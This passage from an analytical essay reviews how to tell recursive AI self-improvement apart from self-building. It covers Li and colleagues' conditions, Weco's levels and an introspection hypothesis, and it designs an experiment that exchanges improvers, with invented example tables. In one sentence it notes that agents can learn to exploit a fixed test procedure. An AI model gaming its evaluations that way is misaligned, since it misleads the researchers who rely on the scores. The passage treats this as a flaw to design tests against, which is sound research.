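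The two results suggest that people still generally choose better than the model. If the model wins 64% of the time when researchers go wrong and 20% when they do well, it would win half of all cases only if researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A model could still be valuable as a second opinion if researchers could tell when to follow it. The rise from 51% to 64% in under six months is a sign of progress, though a Claude model did the judging throughout.

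The evidence that AI speeds up engineering is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can choose research or judge the results. Google has measured a saving in training time, Anthropic and OpenAI have both handed much of their coding and troubleshooting to agents, and METR found faster progress that it attributes mostly to AI. Anthropic thinks faster engineering could be enough for acceleration to compound even if Claude never develops good research taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and major new ideas are years apart. But the method in Epoch AI's test was an incremental improvement to an existing stage of training rather than a major new idea, and the models could not match it even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

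## What evidence would separate recursive self-improvement from self-building?

A laboratory can speed up because its agents write more code, because it buys more chips, or because its agents are getting better at improving agents. Only the last is recursive self-improvement in the usual sense, but according to a July note for METR (2026), different definitions of the term have caused a lot of confusion. For example, Srikanth and colleagues apply it to AIDE², which falls far short of Anthropic's standard of an AI that builds its own successor.

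### Four conditions that a stalled agent can meet

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, set out four conditions for what they call recursive self-design:

1. The target is an AI system whose tools, prompts, memory, workflow or code are open to inspection and change.
2. An AI-driven process proposes the changes, rather than human programmers or random variation.
3. Scores on an external task influence which versions survive.
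4. Surviving versions can be the starting point for later rounds.

The changes also have to affect the agent's design. Adjusting the number of retries would be weak evidence, while a new editing tool or a new way of summarising long records would be stronger. The model's weights can stay fixed, so an agent that wrote the output trimmer and kept building on it would qualify.

Li and colleagues give the Darwin Gödel Machine full marks on all four conditions, although people designed its search loop and the system never changed that loop. Gödel Agent, which revises its own operating logic while running, gets partial marks on all four. The ratings are not entirely consistent, since the Self-Taught Optimizer gets only a partial mark for its target because its model's weights are fixed, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's weights were fixed too.

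An agent can meet all four conditions without getting any better at improving itself. The invented search for 13 repairs meets them, though its expected gains shrink every round. AIDE²'s main run also meets them, though its improver never changed and most of the gain on outside tests came in the first half. One general reason for such slowdowns, according to the University of Cambridge, is that an agent eventually learns everything a fixed test can distinguish. Even an improver that got slightly worse each round would meet the conditions, as long as it occasionally found a change worth keeping.

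The formula that Li and colleagues use has the same gap. They write the process as

Sₜ₊₁ = Ψ(Sₜ, Rₜ, Cₜ),

where S is the agent's design, R is the feedback and C is a set of constraints, such as a sandbox and human oversight. The formula allows the next design to be much better than the current one, slightly better or worse. The four conditions are therefore a good definition of self-building in which versions build on one another. They describe a system in which recursive self-improvement could happen, and a separate measurement has to establish whether it does.

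### Weco's four levels

Weco grades systems by what they achieve instead of how they work. iCompaas' *RSI Lab* quotes the levels from a post that the company published in July 2026:

| Level | What the system does | Where Weco places existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Delegation | Runs the whole research loop, but improves itself more slowly than people would | Probably the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents |
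| 1, Net positive | Improves itself more efficiently than people improve the same system by hand | AIDE², possibly AlphaEvolve |
| 2, Ignition | Produces a version that is a better improver than its predecessor on the same budget | None |
| 3, Inflection | Makes larger gains in each generation with a fixed amount of effort | None |

To reach Level 1, a system must also beat a fair human baseline, improve several times in a row across several benchmarks, and keep to a fixed budget. These requirements are sensible, but they make a system's level depend as much on the human baseline as on the AI. If Weco's engineers had spent a third year on their production agent and made it much better, AIDE² could have dropped to Level 0 without any change to its code. Weco also has an interest in the result, since it built both AIDE² and the human baseline.

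The levels don't form a strict order either, because beating human engineers and beating one's own earlier version are separate achievements. Late improvers from *Hyperagents* did far better than the original improver when moved to a new task, which is close to what Level 2 requires. Yet Weco puts Hyperagents on the lowest level and AIDE² one level higher, although AIDE²'s own comparison of improvers was inconclusive, as Weco acknowledged. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that Weco did not claim Ignition and wrote that it was "not near an intelligence explosion" with its current system.

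Levels 2 and 3 are more useful for identifying recursion because they concern the improver and the size of its gains. Testing them still requires an experiment that can measure both.

### What changes, and where the feedback comes from

The November roadmap by Liu and colleagues sorts systems along two axes. "What Improves" covers the answer to a single task, the model, the harness, the agent's environment, and the improver. "Who Drives Improve" covers the source of the feedback, which can be people, direct results such as software tests, AI judges, or a feedback system that itself evolves. Any kind of feedback can guide changes to any part. Evo-Bench concerns the harness and combines direct results with AI judges, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine concerns the improver and uses evolving feedback.

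Liu and colleagues want researchers to compare the original improver directly with the revised one, because a system can have an editable improver and evolving feedback and still make no progress. Both improvers should start from the same system, with equal budgets and independent tasks, and researchers should separately report the resources used to build the revised improver.

One experiment comes close to separating recursive self-improvement from self-building. MetaRSI-v1 changes its training data, harness and model over successive periods, called terms, and can also revise the policies that govern those changes. In the second term, the system gained 7.2 points with revised policies and 4.9 without the revision. Over five terms, the total gains were 26.2 points with revision and 20.7 without.

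The revised improver was evidently better in this setting, by almost 50% in the second term. But that term alone accounts for 2.3 points of the 5.5-point lead, and the gains shrank from term to term on both paths, as they would if the recursion were fading. The budgets matched only after the revision, so the revised improver also benefited from whatever resources went into producing it.

### The proposed introspection threshold

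In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) look for a property that a system would need before it could keep improving itself. They start from the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who began studying in the late 1940s how machines might build other machines. He thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler ones, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process could become explosive. He also concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs both a working mechanism and a description of that mechanism.

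By analogy, the paper suggests that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, meaning that a system can use an adequate description of itself to simulate its own behaviour and choose what to change. The mathematical basis is Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure g that takes a program and an input x, there is a program e such that

e(x) = g(e, x).

The program e behaves as if it could read its own source code. If g simulates a program and then edits it, e simulates and edits itself. Such a program would still need outside tests, because the paper also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement.

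The theorem shows that introspective programs exist, but not that an AI system has to be one. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from those behind *Hyperagents* and *Self-Harness*) call introspection only a "candidate necessary condition", describe the threshold as a hypothesis and have no scale for measuring it. After reviewing other experiments, they judge that current models have only "quasi-introspection", such as a partial ability to monitor their own reasoning. They also note that many self-improvement loops level off quickly, but unreliable feedback could explain this just as well.

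Much of the requirement is easy to meet for a harness. Xu's agent could read all 49 lines of its own harness, and an agent like it could test a modified copy, so lack of access to its own code is unlikely to be why such an agent stalls. The hypothesis is more interesting for model weights, which an agent can't read the way it reads Python.

Researchers could partly test whether introspection matters by giving two copies of an improver the same budget and letting only one read its own code and run trial copies of itself. If both did equally well, introspection would matter little at the level of the harness. A simpler test, based on von Neumann's distinction, is to measure whether each generation of improver is better or worse than the one before, which requires no theory of introspection.

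### Exchanging the improvers

The most direct way to find out is to take improvers from different generations and give them all the same job. The experiment would run as follows:

1. Researchers give the original improver, generation 0, a fixed budget to improve its own code. They freeze the result as generation 1, give it the same budget to produce generation 2, and continue to generation 3.
2. Each of the four improvers receives a copy of the same starting agent, which comes from an unrelated project and already works properly.
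3. All four use the same frozen model and have the same budget in dollars, which covers testing as well as editing. They can't change themselves during this stage.
4. Each improver chooses its best new agent using one set of tasks. The researchers then score that agent on held-out tasks of a different kind.
5. The researchers repeat everything, including the first step, many times.

The starting agent should be unrelated to the improvers because an improver may have learned the particular faults of its own family of agents. In Weco's test, both improvers worked on the step-47 version of the research agent, so one of them was rewriting a copy of itself. The starting agent also has to work properly, because otherwise a single obvious repair, such as correcting the format of its answers, could produce most of the gain. Finally, it needs room to improve. An agent that starts at 40% can gain 22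 points, but one that starts at 85% can gain at most 15.

A budget in dollars is fairer than a fixed number of new versions because, as Liu and colleagues note, the same number of versions can cost different amounts to write and check. If the test procedure stays the same, an agent that has learned to exploit it can do so even on new tasks, so the final test should change both the tasks and how the agent receives them and submits answers. Wen's criteria for self-improvement include keeping existing abilities, so the researchers should also rerun tasks that the starting agent could already do.

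The first step needs repeating because a family of improvers can do well by chance. Fifty tests of one generation-3 improver would measure that improver precisely, but they couldn't show whether the process usually produces good ones. For example, the number of accepted rewrites varied a lot across AIDE²'s three full runs.

The experiment also needs a control that draws at random from finished edits that other improvers wrote for other agents, then tests and selects them in the same way. Changing characters at random would be a less fair control, because it would break nearly every program and make any improver look good by comparison. The pool should hold working code as well as ideas, because the quality of the code matters. Li and colleagues point out that two versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine both aimed at more precise file editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

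Suppose the control, which tries plausible edits without any diagnosis and keeps the ones that score well, adds 4 points on the held-out tasks. If generation 0 adds 6 points and generation 3 adds 10, the improver's contribution beyond the control has grown from 2 points to 6.

The table gives some possible results, all invented, for the points that each improver adds to the same starting agent.

| Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Interpretation |
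|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Self-building without a better improver |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Each improver is worse than the last |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | Recursion that fades |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | Improvers get better at a steady rate |
| 6 | 9 | 14 | 22 | Improvers get better at an accelerating rate |

All five could meet Li and colleagues' four conditions. The last three are identical up to generation 1, so comparing the original improver with only one successor can't distinguish them.

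How many repeats the experiment needs depends on the noise. If the gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of 4 × √(2/n). An expected difference of 3 points, as between generations 0 and 1, needs 15 runs of each to be at least twice its standard error. A difference of 1 point needs 128. Fifteen runs would therefore be enough to tell 10 from 22 in generation 3, but not to tell whether the fading series had stopped rising or was still rising slowly.

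With 15 families, the researchers would need 45 runs to produce the new improvers, 60 to compare the four generations and 15 for the control. If each cost as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 run on SWE-bench, the total would be about $2.6 million. A large AI company could easily afford this, but Srikanth and colleagues found even a few more runs too expensive. Cheaper tasks would help if they still left enough room for improvement.

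### Better improvers and harder improvements

Even a result of 6, 9, 14 and 22 would not guarantee that progress accelerates in practice. The experiment gives every improver the same starting agent, whereas in a real run each improver has to work on an agent that its predecessors have already improved. To measure both effects, researchers could test every improver on several starting agents, from the least developed (A) to the most (D). In this invented example, each step from A to D halves the gain:

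| Improver | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | **6** | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Generation 1 | 9 | **4.5** | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Generation 2 | 14 | 7 | **3.5** | 1.8 |
| Generation 3 | 22 | 11 | 5.5 | **2.8** |

The improvers get better along each column, and the work gets harder along each row. An ordinary run would follow the bold diagonal, with gains of 6, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.8 points. The search would appear to level off, even though the latest improver is almost four times as good as the first.

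This system would reach Weco's Level 2, because newer versions are better improvers on the same budget, but not Level 3, because the gains in the actual run are shrinking. The gains would grow only if the improvers got better faster than the work got harder.

Burtsev's model of a laboratory balances the same two effects, under the names recursive gain and frontier hardening. In the table, the improvers become about 1.54 times as good per generation while the work becomes twice as hard. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.43/0.69, or about 0.6. That corresponds roughly to an R of 0.6 for the harness alone, below the threshold of 1, if nothing is lost between generations.

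Researchers should also record how long each generation takes, because progress can speed up over calendar time even when the gains per generation shrink, if the generations get shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If every generation takes a month, gains of 6, 9, 14 and 22 points are rapid growth, but growth at that pace wouldn't become infinite in a finite time.

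### What the experiment would leave out

With a frozen model, the experiment can't detect gains made through training. A series of gains that fades with one model might resume with the next, especially if the agents' own work had helped to train it. No harness experiment can meet Anthropic's definition, since none involves an AI that develops its successor. MetaRSI-v1 does include changes to the model, so an exchange of improvers that includes weights is feasible on a small scale. Doing the same with a leading model would mean paying for several large training runs.

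People would still choose the starting agent, the tasks, the budget and when each generation ends. An improver that is good at adding missing tools might do very well on an agent without web search and poorly on one that already has it. Testing several starting agents chosen by people outside the project would reduce this problem. The experiment also excludes the kind of help Safdar and Saadeldin provided when they revived a stalled image-recognition search by giving the agent access to research papers. It could therefore underestimate what people and agents achieve together.

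The experiment needs fixed budgets for a fair comparison, so it can't measure the effect of laboratories' growing budgets. It also can't measure the effects of slow reviews or waits for training runs. Burtsev's model includes all three.

Outsiders also can't test the most important improvers, because the strongest models and harnesses are inside the laboratories. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic was published without much of its best evidence.

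An exchange of improvers might require less disclosure. An outside evaluator could supply the starting agent and the hidden tasks, and the laboratory could run its improvers from, say, January, April, July and October on that agent, with the same model and budget each time. Publishing the four gains and their uncertainties would reveal little about how the laboratory trains its models. The evaluator would need enough access to check that the model and budget were the same.
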